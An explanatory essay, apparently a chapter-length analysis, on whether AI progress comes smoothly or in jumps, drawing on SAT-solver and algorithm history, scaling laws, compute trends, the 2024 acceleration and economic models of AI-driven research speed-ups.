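In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tested how much of the progress came from the programs themselves. They ran old solvers on a computer from 2019 and new solvers on one from 1999, using 200 formulas and allowing 15 minutes for each. The table shows how many formulas each solver completed, including on computers from its own era.

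| Solver | On the 1999 computer | On the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

New programs on the old computer solved an average of 94 formulas, and old programs on the new computer solved an average of 80. Fichte and colleagues also counted the formulas that at least one program in a group could solve, and both groups reached 124. Twenty years of better programs therefore helped at least as much as twenty years of better hardware.

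New hardware and new programs together helped much more than either did alone. Old programs on the old computer solved an average of 53 formulas. New hardware alone added 27 and new programs alone added 41, but together they added 138, so about half of the total improvement appeared only when both were present. Part of this may be due to the choice of formulas, since the count can rise steeply when many are only slightly too hard to solve. Developers also tune modern solvers for modern computers. Still, the result suggests that the value of an algorithm can depend on the machine that runs it.

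The experiment compares only two dates, so it can't show whether progress between them was sudden. There is some evidence of one large step in the late 1990s, when solvers began to record the reason for each dead end in their search and avoid repeating it. Fichte and colleagues also tested solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in the styles of different periods. On the 2019 computer, Knuth's version of the older search method solved 4 formulas and the version that learned from dead ends solved 98. When a program simplified the formulas first, the two versions solved 45 and 104, so simplification also mattered.

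Logic solvers sometimes became much faster on individual formulas. Grace reports one that took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, making it about 16,000 times faster. However, a researcher had picked such examples to illustrate rapid progress, and it is unclear whether they all ran on the same hardware. In the regular SAT competitions from 2007 to 2011, industrial problems and problems handwritten by researchers took on average 35 per cent less time to solve after two years. The reduction for individual problems ranged from almost zero to almost 100 per cent.

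Progress on a particular formula may therefore come in a jump even when average performance improves steadily. Different formulas respond to different tricks, so averaging smooths this record more than it would for AI's abilities, which are closely connected.

Optimisation solvers have improved faster. Companies use them to find the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many aircraft to assign to a route. One commercial solver, CPLEX, roughly doubled in speed each year between 1991 and 2007 when tested on 1,852 real problems. Some versions brought more than five times as much progress as others. Grace notes that these solvers drew attention because they had improved so much, so their pace is probably unusual.

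### When a gain grows with the size of the problem

Most of the improvements so far are gains in average speed or strength. Computer scientists also look for improvements in an algorithm's complexity class, which describes how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. For example, one way of sorting a list of n items might take about n² steps, and a better one about n × log₂ n.

| Items in the list | Steps with the slower method | Steps with the faster method | Gain |
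|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100 times |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000 times |
| 1 billion | 10^18 | 30 billion | 33 million times |

The discovery is the same in each row, but it saves far more time on a longer list. The speedup can be even larger when the old method's steps grow exponentially. If one method takes 2^n steps and another takes n³, they take 1,024 and 1,000 steps for 10 items. For 100 items, the second method is about 10^24 times as fast, which makes a calculation that was impossible in practice easy.

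Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace improvements in 113 families of algorithms, each made up of exact methods for solving one problem. About half of the families had improved little or not at all, but 14 per cent had improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year on average, usually because researchers had replaced an exponential-time method with a much faster one. The gains in algorithms were "large, but infrequent", while hardware improved smoothly.

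This kind of software normally improves in jumps. The average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm, so there was hardly any trend to break, and AI Impacts' robustness test would exclude most of these jumps for that reason. The survey suggests that software progress looks smooth partly because many improvements are added together, and that a single family mostly doesn't improve until somebody finds a better algorithm.

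These discoveries are uncommon in any one family. From 1940 to 2019, an algorithm that took about n² steps had a 0.5 per cent chance per year of improving to about n steps, or about 5 per cent per decade. The 1970s were particularly productive. Researchers improved 34 per cent of the families they already knew in that decade, and the rate has fallen since. Some algorithms have reached the theoretical limit, and the easiest discoveries may already have been made.

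The enormous percentages also exaggerate the practical effect. Sherry and Thompson compare later methods with the first algorithm in each family, often a brute-force approach that nobody would use on a large problem. For example, the naive way to build the most efficient search tree takes exponential time. In 1971 Knuth reduced this to n³, and two other researchers reduced it to n log n the same year. The theoretical gain is almost unlimited, but no industry saw savings on that scale, because none had been running the exponential version on large data.

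Some improvements of this kind have mattered a great deal to the economy. The fast Fourier transform, which became widely known in 1965, reduced the work of splitting a signal of n samples into its frequencies from about n² steps to about n log n, and digital communications and medical imaging now depend on it. Sherry and Thompson's examples include finding the closest match in a database, where better algorithms bring a 15-fold gain for 100 items and a gain of about 4 million times for 100 million. Search engines and recommendation systems solve similar problems.

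An algorithm in a better complexity class can also be useless in practice. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the computation in a neural network, so a faster method would be extremely valuable. Theorists found one in 1990 that needs fewer steps for sufficiently large matrices, but its fixed overhead is so high that Sherry and Thompson know of no working implementation. Such cases seem to be rare, since fixed overhead did not generally rise in the algorithm families they could check. Conversely, SAT and optimisation solvers have become far more useful even though their worst cases can still take exponential time.

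The survey covers only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer. Neural networks give approximate answers and have no complexity class in this sense, but some improvements to their design bring gains that grow with scale.

### Few large gains or many small ones in language models

A smooth record of language-model efficiency could come from hundreds of small improvements or from a few large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which. An earlier estimate put the total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern model, removed its improvements one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed.

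Most of the improvements were worth less than a factor of two. They also overlapped, so multiplying the separate gains predicted an advantage of 21.7 times over the LSTM, an older kind of network, when the actual figure was 7.9. Even with generous allowances for things the experiment left out, such as better data, the total gain at this small scale was less than 100 times.

The missing gains seem to come from scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained models of different sizes, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount of computation. They estimate that the advantage was about 77-fold with the computation typical of 2017, when the transformer appeared, and about 352-fold with that of 2023. The next largest gain, 3.7-fold, came from better balancing model size against the amount of training text. The smaller improvements together added a 2.6-fold gain. Multiplied together,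 these gains come to about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the total and the better balance for another 16.

Whether the transformer was a jump depends on the trend used for comparison. Average progress over the period was 2.1 times a year by this estimate and 2.8 times by the earlier one. At those rates, the transformer's 77-fold gain equals four to six years of progress, too little to count as a moderate discontinuity. But these averages include the transformer itself. The smaller improvements alone would have raised efficiency by only about 9 per cent a year, and at that rate the transformer's gain equals about 50 years of progress, well above the threshold.

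The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, however, grew by a further factor of 4.6 between 2017 and 2023 because developers kept using more computation, without any new invention. A single large idea can produce years of apparently steady algorithmic progress. The better balance between model size and the amount of training text shows the same effect. Developers followed mistaken advice from 2020 until a correction appeared in 2022, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this took so long partly because the mistake made little difference until training runs became huge.

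Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress comes more in jumps than smooth forecasts assume, but their evidence is thin. They trained models with at most about 10^17 or 10^18 operations and extrapolated to about 10^22. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticises an earlier version of the study for extrapolating over five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues may also have failed to find the best settings for the LSTM, which researchers have studied much less at large scale. The transformer is also a single example, which is not enough to estimate how often such ideas come along.

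Better data may be a smoother source of progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on different combinations of published model designs and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At the largest scale they tested, the improvement in data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in computation, and the improvement in design helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. These designs were all transformers, so the comparison leaves out the largest known gain in design. Small models may also benefit more than large ones from carefully selected data, and many design changes are useful mainly because they keep very large training runs from failing.

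Gains from data came to about 1.5 times a year. If data had also improved that fast before 2017, the trend would have been steeper, and the transformer would have been very roughly nine years ahead of it instead of 50.

Epoch AI thinks that data and scale-dependent ideas both matter, but that neither explains everything. Capabilities improved in the year before its analysis without much growth in training computation, which is easier to explain by better data. Some of the gain comes from training a small model on the output of a larger one. In one early example, the small model kept 97 per cent of the larger one's ability with about 3 per cent of the training computation. But this method requires an existing larger model, so it reduces the computation needed for existing abilities without necessarily improving the best models.

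The largest recent improvement in method was probably the training of reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that it was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, though the models cost more to run. At a sixfold improvement per year, that is about 15 months of progress. nostalgebraist suspects that this change explains two accelerations, at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. If so, companies can adopt the same idea more than a year apart, which spreads out its effect on the industry.

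Another idea like the transformer could have a more sudden effect now than in 2017, because developers have much more computation. It might also be easy to miss at first. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a method that multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small training run and by four in one 100,000 times as large. Some methods may even make small models worse. Researchers who test ideas on small models could reject such a method for years, and the first company to try it at full scale would get most of the gain at once.

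The gain would come more slowly if the idea needed more computation than anyone had. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which better algorithms stop helping once they outpace the available training compute. Even a sudden jump in algorithms would then raise ability only as fast as developers could add compute. By Gundlach and colleagues' estimates, discovering the transformer in 2023 instead of 2017 would have brought an immediate 352-fold gain, rather than a 77-fold gain followed by six years of gradual growth.

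## Is AI progress smooth because computing power and investment grow smoothly?

Gradualists also have an argument that doesn't depend on historical examples. Companies steadily increase their spending on AI, so the computation they use to train models grows steadily too. A model's performance depends on this training compute in a regular way, which researchers call a scaling law, so ability should also rise steadily.

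If AI progress is smooth because computing power and investment grow smoothly, then we have a cause of smooth progress that people can check in AI itself, which the historical record doesn't provide. But this argument fails if spending jumps, ability doesn't follow compute closely, or something other than compute drives much of the progress.

### What a scaling law predicts

The best-known scaling laws are about loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text. In their simplest form:

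loss = E + A / C^α

C is the training compute, and E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute. A and α are constants that researchers estimate by training models of several sizes. Suppose E is 0.5, α is 0.05 and a model has a loss of 1.0, of which 0.5 is avoidable. Ten times as much compute divides the avoidable part by 10^0.05, or about 1.12, which reduces it to 0.45 and the total loss to 0.95.

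With these illustrative numbers, halving the avoidable loss would take about a million times as much compute. A scaling law of this kind makes the result of a larger training run predictable, and it means that a sudden increase in spending reduces loss only slightly.

Loss is not the same as ability, however, and the formula doesn't show when a model will be able to write a correct proof or book a journey. Ho and colleagues fitted a similar relation to their scale of general ability:

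ability = k × ln(C) + b

Here k is how much ability rises with compute, and b represents the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from three families of LLaMA models, whose members differ in compute but share a training recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Ten times as much compute adds 0.168 × ln(10), or about 0.39 units. The best models have been gaining 0.55 units a year, so a company that suddenly spent ten times as much on training would gain about eight months of progress.

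This holds only if b stays the same, and companies have been raising b without necessarily improving how well their models predict text. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Among models that predicted text equally well before their later training, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose 52 per cent as fast as the best open-weight scores did, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75 per cent. Someone who tracked only loss would therefore miss about half of the progress in these models. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models.

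### Was GPT-3 a jump?

People discussing Nuño Sempere's survey of 50 technologies disagreed about whether GPT-3 was a jump in technique, in spending or in neither. Sempere had suggested it might be a discontinuity for language models. Rohin Shah thought it was close to a textbook case of continuous progress. As he understood it, OpenAI had noticed that language models improved with size according to a law, built a much larger one to test whether the law still held, and found that it did.

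One commenter replied that what mattered was how far GPT-3 had lowered the best perplexity anyone had achieved, not the law or OpenAI's reasons for testing it. Shah said he hadn't worked out the numbers, but he thought any jump made by moving further along a predicted curve would be a jump in investment. Forecasters can study investment separately, and he thought a very large jump in it was unlikely.

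The available numbers support him fairly well. Charts in OpenAI's paper show no break in GPT-3's loss. GPT-3's size is more surprising. It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Four months earlier, the largest language model, Microsoft's Turing NLG, had 17 billion, and a year before that, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. If size was growing about elevenfold a year, another tenfold increase should have taken nearly a year, so GPT-3 came seven or eight months early, though that trend is based on only two models.

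The jump was larger in training compute. According to Epoch AI's data, GPT-3 used about 160 times as much as the largest GPT-2, released less than seven months earlier. If compute was growing tenfold a year, that was 2.2 years of growth, which put GPT-3 a little over a year and a half ahead of the trend. But this comparison leaves out the larger models that other companies trained in between. GPT-3 was therefore a jump in spending rather than in technique or text prediction, and that jump was well below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

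Another participant objected that a model could be on trend in perplexity and still be a discontinuity in reasoning or coding. This is a fair objection to judging GPT-3 by perplexity alone, though the participant doubted that GPT-3 was a discontinuity in anything strategically important.

To be consistent, forecasters who don't count a jump in AI spending as a technological jump should also exclude the historical jumps that came from sudden increases in resources. This would lower the base rate of jumps.

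A more recent case may be Anthropic's Mythos. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that it costs about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it is about five times as large. Anthropic may have brought progress forward by making an unusually big increase in training compute. If compute also rose fivefold, the formula of Ho and colleagues gives a gain of 0.168 × ln(5) = 0.27 units, or six months of ordinary progress. That is close to Mythos Preview's seven-month lead in cybersecurity, although the two figures come from different scales. A company can't keep increasing compute this fast, so slower progress should follow the jump unless something else changes.

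### More compute does not always mean a better model

If AI ability simply followed training compute, it should improve more slowly when compute grows more slowly. OpenAI's models provide a rough test. The table shows their training compute, from Epoch AI's data, and their 50 per cent time horizons, from METR.

| Model | Release | Training operations | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (largest version) | November 2019 | 1.9 × 10^21 | 2 seconds |
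| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 2 hours 17 minutes |

Training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but only about 1.6-fold a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Yet the time horizon doubled every six to seven months in both periods. OpenAI keeps its compute secret, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's training took between 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations. Even at the top of that range, training compute grew only about 2.6-fold a year. These figures also leave out the computation a model uses while answering, which rose sharply with reasoning models.

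The industry's largest training runs did keep growing. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, used 5 × 10^26 operations in training. That is 24 times as many as GPT-4, or growth of about 3.9-fold a year, close to the fourfold trend that Berg and Ho used. But GPT-5, released a month later, used about an eighth as much training compute as Grok 4 and scored slightly higher on both the capabilities index and METR's tasks.

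Grok 4 used more training compute than GPT-5, which alone should have put it about 0.34 units higher on the capability scale built by Ho and colleagues. It scored 0.14 units lower. To account for the whole difference, OpenAI's methods would have to be about 17 times as efficient as xAI's, though this figure depends on uncertain estimates of both models' compute. The compute used in the largest training runs and the capability of the best models both grow smoothly, but the two trends run through different models, so one can't simply explain the other.

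China's DeepSeek is another example. Export controls limited its access to advanced chips, and Epoch AI reports that it trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million processor-hours. The model came out 21 months after GPT-4 and scored seven points higher on the capabilities index, with about a sixth of the training compute.

### How much progress comes from algorithms?

Algorithmic progress is the most likely explanation for the gains that compute doesn't account for. Ho and colleagues estimate that it cuts the compute needed for a given ability about sixfold a year. In their formula, b rose by 0.297 units a year among the best models. Raising ability by 0.168 units takes e times as much compute, so the yearly gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about six.

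If training compute also grows fourfold a year, it adds 0.168 × ln(4) = 0.23 units a year. Algorithms then account for 0.30 of the total 0.53 units, or 56 per cent. The total is close to the observed 0.55, but this doesn't independently confirm it, because Ho and colleagues calculated b by subtracting the effect of compute from ability. The algorithmic share is about 48 per cent if k comes from the LLaMA 2 family, and about 71 per cent if it comes from LLaMA 3.1.

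Algorithmic progress in this calculation means everything that raises ability without extra training compute, including better data as well as better methods. The formula assumes that the gain is the same at every scale, which was not true of the transformer. Ho and colleagues' range runs from no reduction at all to a 50-fold reduction a year, and they attribute much of its width to uncertainty about k.

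MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an even higher estimate of 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025, compared with threefold in an earlier study of pretraining. It measures catch-up progress, or how quickly the compute needed for an ability falls once some model has reached it. One critic objected that the result depends largely on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which made it unusually easy for later models to match them with much less. The higher estimate may be right for how soon competitors can copy a frontier model with much less compute, but it is probably too high for how fast the most efficient methods improve.

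In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that this count includes the later stages of training as well as pretraining. Fourfold annual growth from GPT-4 would have brought training runs to about 1.3 × 10^27 operations by March 2026, more than thirteen times what most of these Claude models used.

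The disclosure covers only "most" models, so Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable lines, could still have used more than 10^26 operations, as Vladimir Nesov notes in a comment on backslashN's post. If so, the company's largest advances may have needed more compute than the disclosure suggests. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish called compute an important foundation for AI research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). But he also said that compute tracks the pace of the frontier less closely than people expect. Anthropic now recommends that regulation of large developers' models begin at 10^25 operations, because a threshold of 10^26 can miss capable models.

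These figures seriously weaken the inheritance argument. If half or more of AI progress comes from better methods and data, steady growth in compute can make at most half of that progress smooth. The rest is smooth only if algorithmic progress also comes in many small steps, and it sometimes doesn't, as with the transformer. A jump might not appear in the compute figures. Kaplan's charts end with three models that Anthropic had not released. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) describes the latest, from November 2026, as a marked leap over Fable 5.2. Nesov guesses that even the strongest of the three may have improved because of new training methods rather than a larger size.

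Gradualists can answer that better algorithms need compute too. Researchers have to test their ideas, and each test takes computing time. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, to show how this might work:

rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour stayed the same, doubling research compute would make software progress 2^0.45 = 1.37 times as fast. Smooth growth in a company's total stock of chips would then make algorithmic progress somewhat smoother, even if the compute used for individual training runs grew unevenly. This could be how OpenAI kept up its pace between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

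*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes a stronger version of this argument. Its model links spending on compute to algorithmic progress. Because time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, the paper infers that the growth of time horizons must be proportional to the growth of compute. But two steady trends over the same years can't show that one causes the other, and many other things about the industry also grew in that period. The model also assumes that software improvements can't keep accelerating without more compute, so it can't be evidence against that possibility, which is the one that most worries people who expect a fast takeoff.

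### The break in 2024

AI ability began improving faster in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI fitted two connected lines to the best scores on its index and found that the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year in April 2024. The 90 per cent interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times. Growth in METR's time horizons accelerated by 40 per cent that October.

These two lines can't show whether there was also a level jump, because Epoch AI required them to meet. In a later analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models, with slopes of 14 and 6 points a year. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for other models, equal to about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

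The break was therefore both a jump in level and an increase in the growth rate, but the faster growth has mattered more. By June 2026 the new line was about 18 points above where the old one would have been, and the initial jump accounts for only about a quarter of that gap. If both lines continued, the gap would equal ten years of progress at the old rate by 2032, even though no single model would have jumped ahead by even one year of that progress.

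The cause of the change is less clear. Epoch AI's separate lines, extended backwards, meet in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model. This may be why a fit that forces the lines to meet puts the break in spring. But progress also sped up among models without reasoning. Their best score rose by 0.3 points between March 2023 and February 2024, then by 11 points in the following year. The early scores are very uncertain, so the near-standstill before February 2024 may not be real. If it is real, part of the speed-up began before reasoning models.

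One benchmark, WeirdML V2, shows no acceleration. It tests models on writing machine-learning code, and a single straight line fits the results best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. There was also only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The method Ho and colleagues used to look for accelerations wrongly found one in 38 per cent of artificial data sets that had none, so they recommend using it alongside other evidence. Several measures show an acceleration, which makes a false alarm less likely, though many of the measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming.

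Neither side of the takeoff debate seems to have predicted this particular break. The level jump was small, which fits Christiano's expectation in 2021 that machine learning would become less jumpy, and it was far smaller than the leap Yudkowsky has in mind. But someone who had extended the smooth trend in September 2024 would have underestimated the next year's models. The inheritance argument also doesn't explain why the slope doubled, since the largest training runs did not begin growing much faster.

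One possible explanation is that companies changed how they divided their compute. If a company spends 100 units of compute on pretraining and one on reinforcement learning, raising reinforcement learning to 100 units increases it a hundredfold but only about doubles the total. Something like this seems to have happened. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's o3 used about 10 per cent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and slides from Grok 4's launch imply that the figure for that model was close to 100 per cent. A smooth total can therefore hide a sudden rise in one use of compute, so forecasters need figures for each stage of training. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines a later speed-up at Anthropic, which may have a different cause.

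Larger training runs could also have produced a jump. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt noted that there had been no very large jumps by August 2025, even though several companies had carried out runs much bigger than GPT-4's and greatly increased their reinforcement learning. He had thought it plausible that models would by then complete eight-hour tasks half the time, but GPT-5 reached that success rate on tasks of only a little over two hours. This task length, called the time horizon, had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 210 days historically. He thought a one-time gain from o3 might explain the faster doubling.

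This is reasonable evidence that scale alone doesn't cause jumps in AI progress, but it was a poor guide to the following months. Greenblatt expected horizons to double about every 170 days, which would have put them at nearly five hours by February 2026. Even the low end of METR's very wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was above that, although METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime. A reader of Greenblatt's post had also warned against concluding much from GPT-5, since OpenAI may have designed it to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible.

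### What could end the trend in compute

Training compute can't grow fourfold a year indefinitely, because the largest runs would become too expensive. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 operations in mid-2025, and five more years of fourfold growth would bring the largest runs to about 5 × 10^29. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet used 2.7 × 10^25, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that training it cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If the cost was $30 million, a run of 5 × 10^29 operations would cost about $560 billion at the same price per operation. Chips will become cheaper, but even if the price per operation fell fivefold, the run would still cost about $110 billion.

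Greenblatt expected the growth of compute to begin slowing around 2029. The growth of compute for reinforcement learning may slow sooner, because it started from a low level. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, its compute can't grow much faster than the company's total supply. According to Epoch AI, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could sustain their pace of scaling reinforcement learning for only another one or two years. If the 2024 speed-up came mainly from this scaling, the steeper trend may be temporary. The trend had not clearly ended in Epoch AI's public data to September 2026, although no released model had set a new record since June.

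A shortage of compute would slow AI more if algorithms need compute to improve. Suppose growth in all compute falls from fourfold to twofold a year. If algorithmic progress continues unchanged, Ho and colleagues' formula gives 0.41 units of ability a year instead of 0.53, about 22 per cent less. If Whitfill and colleagues are right that progress is proportional to compute growth, time horizons would take twice as long to double.

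## Does AI that speeds up AI research break the comparison?

A slowdown in computing power would matter less if AI did more of the research that improves AI. In recursive self-improvement, AI does research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Nothing in the historical record works this way. The *Great Eastern* didn't help anyone design a larger ship, and a material that superconducts at 90 kelvin can't do the research needed to find one that superconducts at 100. This difference is more likely to matter than most, because it could change the speed of progress.

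In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky treats self-improvement as a question about returns on investment. A more capable AI can put its extra ability back into AI research. Progress speeds up if each round yields more improvement than the one before, and may die away if each yields less. Yudkowsky argues from human evolution that these returns need not fall off quickly. Our ancestors' brains kept growing for a very long time, which suggests that extra brainpower was still a net advantage when brains were already large. He doesn't think this settles how fast AI will improve. He proposes that each side write down the returns it assumes as a curve, so that others can test it against evidence.

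### Why most feedback loops don't run away

AI Impacts replies that positive feedback loops are common, but very rarely move fast enough and far enough to dominate the world. For example, engineers use computers to design faster computers, and steelworks use steel machinery to make steel. So anyone who argues that AI breaks the comparison has to show that its feedback loop is much stronger than the others, not just that AI could help to improve AI.

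The history of computer chips seems to weaken the reply that earlier technologies also sped up their own improvement without causing runaway growth. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore doubled about four times while density doubled about 20 times. Returns that high would be more than enough for runaway growth if chips did the research and denser chips did proportionately more of it. Growth stayed steady because chips still needed people to do the research. If other past feedback loops failed to run away mainly for the same reason, as they may have, they are a poor guide to AI that can do research without people.

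Christiano accepts that AI will speed up AI research but doesn't think it will do so suddenly, because he expects slightly worse versions of any technology to come first. An AI that helps researchers a little should come before one that makes research twice as fast, which should come before one that makes it ten times as fast. On this view, self-improvement is a further stage in a long acceleration of growth, and even the growth rate needn't jump.

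The main objection is that there may be a threshold below which self-improvement eventually stops. Suppose each improvement an AI finds leads it to k more. If k is less than 1, a single improvement leads to 1 / (1 − k) improvements, including the first. That is 2 if k is 0.5, 10 if k is 0.9 and 100 if k is 0.99. Once k reaches 1, the process never stops by itself. An AI just below the threshold would already get very large gains from its own research, as Christiano would expect. But people would see those gains only if k rose slowly. If one new model took k from 0.5 to 1.1, there would be little warning.

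### The returns to software research

A standard model from the economics of research shows when the loop speeds up:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of software, meaning how much ability developers get from a given amount of compute. E is research effort. The exponent λ measures how strongly extra effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as software gets better.

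While people do the research, E depends on how many of them a company can hire. Once AI does all of it, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same computers do twice as much research, so E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last.

Suppose β is 1. Each doubling then takes 13 per cent less time than the one before if λ is 1.2, and 23 per cent more if λ is 0.7. The table shows the effect if the first doubling takes 4.6 months, the pace of a sixfold improvement per year.

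| λ | 5 doublings (32 times) | 10 doublings (about 1,000 times) | 20 doublings (about a million times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 18 months | 27 months | 34 months |
| 1.0 | 23 months | 46 months | 7.7 years |
| 0.7 | 37 months | 11.7 years | 105 years |

With λ at 1.2, the formula gives infinitely good software after 36 months. That is impossible because there is a limit to how efficient a computation can become, and the model is useful only well short of that limit. But it shows how much depends on λ, which nobody has measured well. The first two rows differ by only five months after five doublings, so it would be hard to distinguish an accelerating loop from a steady one using early data.

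Researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β, called r. It is the number of times software doubles in the long run for each doubling of research effort. The loop accelerates if r is above 1. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated r for several kinds of software. They put it a little below 1 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for computer vision. In 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research organisation Forethought, put r for AI research between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2. If every value in that range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the chance that r is above 1 is about 58 per cent.

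These estimates come from a period when people did the research, and they depend on how researchers measure effort. Counting only programmers, for instance, leaves out the growth in the computing power they had for tests, and so overstates how much their labour contributed to the gains.

### Whether compute would hold AI researchers back

A company that replaced all its researchers with AI would still need chips to run experiments. Erdil argued in 2025 that a shortage of compute for experiments would probably stop software from improving explosively by itself. Davidson thinks such a shortage might matter only after a lot of progress.

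Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. In the growth model, this means that research effort rises with A^0.55 if labour rises with A and compute stays fixed. A λ of 1.2 then acts like 1.2 × 0.55 = 0.66, and each doubling takes 27 per cent longer than the last. A loop that would accelerate if both inputs grew would therefore slow down on a fixed stock of chips. Accelerating with fixed compute would require r above 1.8.

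But better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a new method trains a model with half the compute, a laboratory can run twice as many tests of that size on the same chips, which restores part of the lost acceleration. This helps less when researchers have to test an idea at the largest scale, as they would have had to do to see the transformer's full advantage.

Compute could also be a harder limit than Tadepalli's formula implies. In his version, enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. In a stricter version, it can't:

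effort = 1 / (0.55 / labour + 0.45 / compute)

If labour and compute both start at 1, ten times as much labour raises effort to only 1.98, and unlimited labour could not raise it above 2.2. With the first formula, ten times as much labour makes progress 3.5 times as fast, and there is no ceiling. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to test which kind of formula fits. When they counted compute in the usual way, labour could replace it easily. When they allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed to test ideas at the frontier, labour could hardly replace it at all. The existing data therefore did not show which kind of formula fits, and evidence from a company that already relied heavily on AI to do its research would be far more useful.

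### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published the first detailed evidence of that sort on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed around 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it provided free use of its models.

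METR estimates that progress on well-specified tasks is now roughly twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

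METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed when the speed-up began in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Some researchers at Anthropic saw early signs that it might soon be able to.

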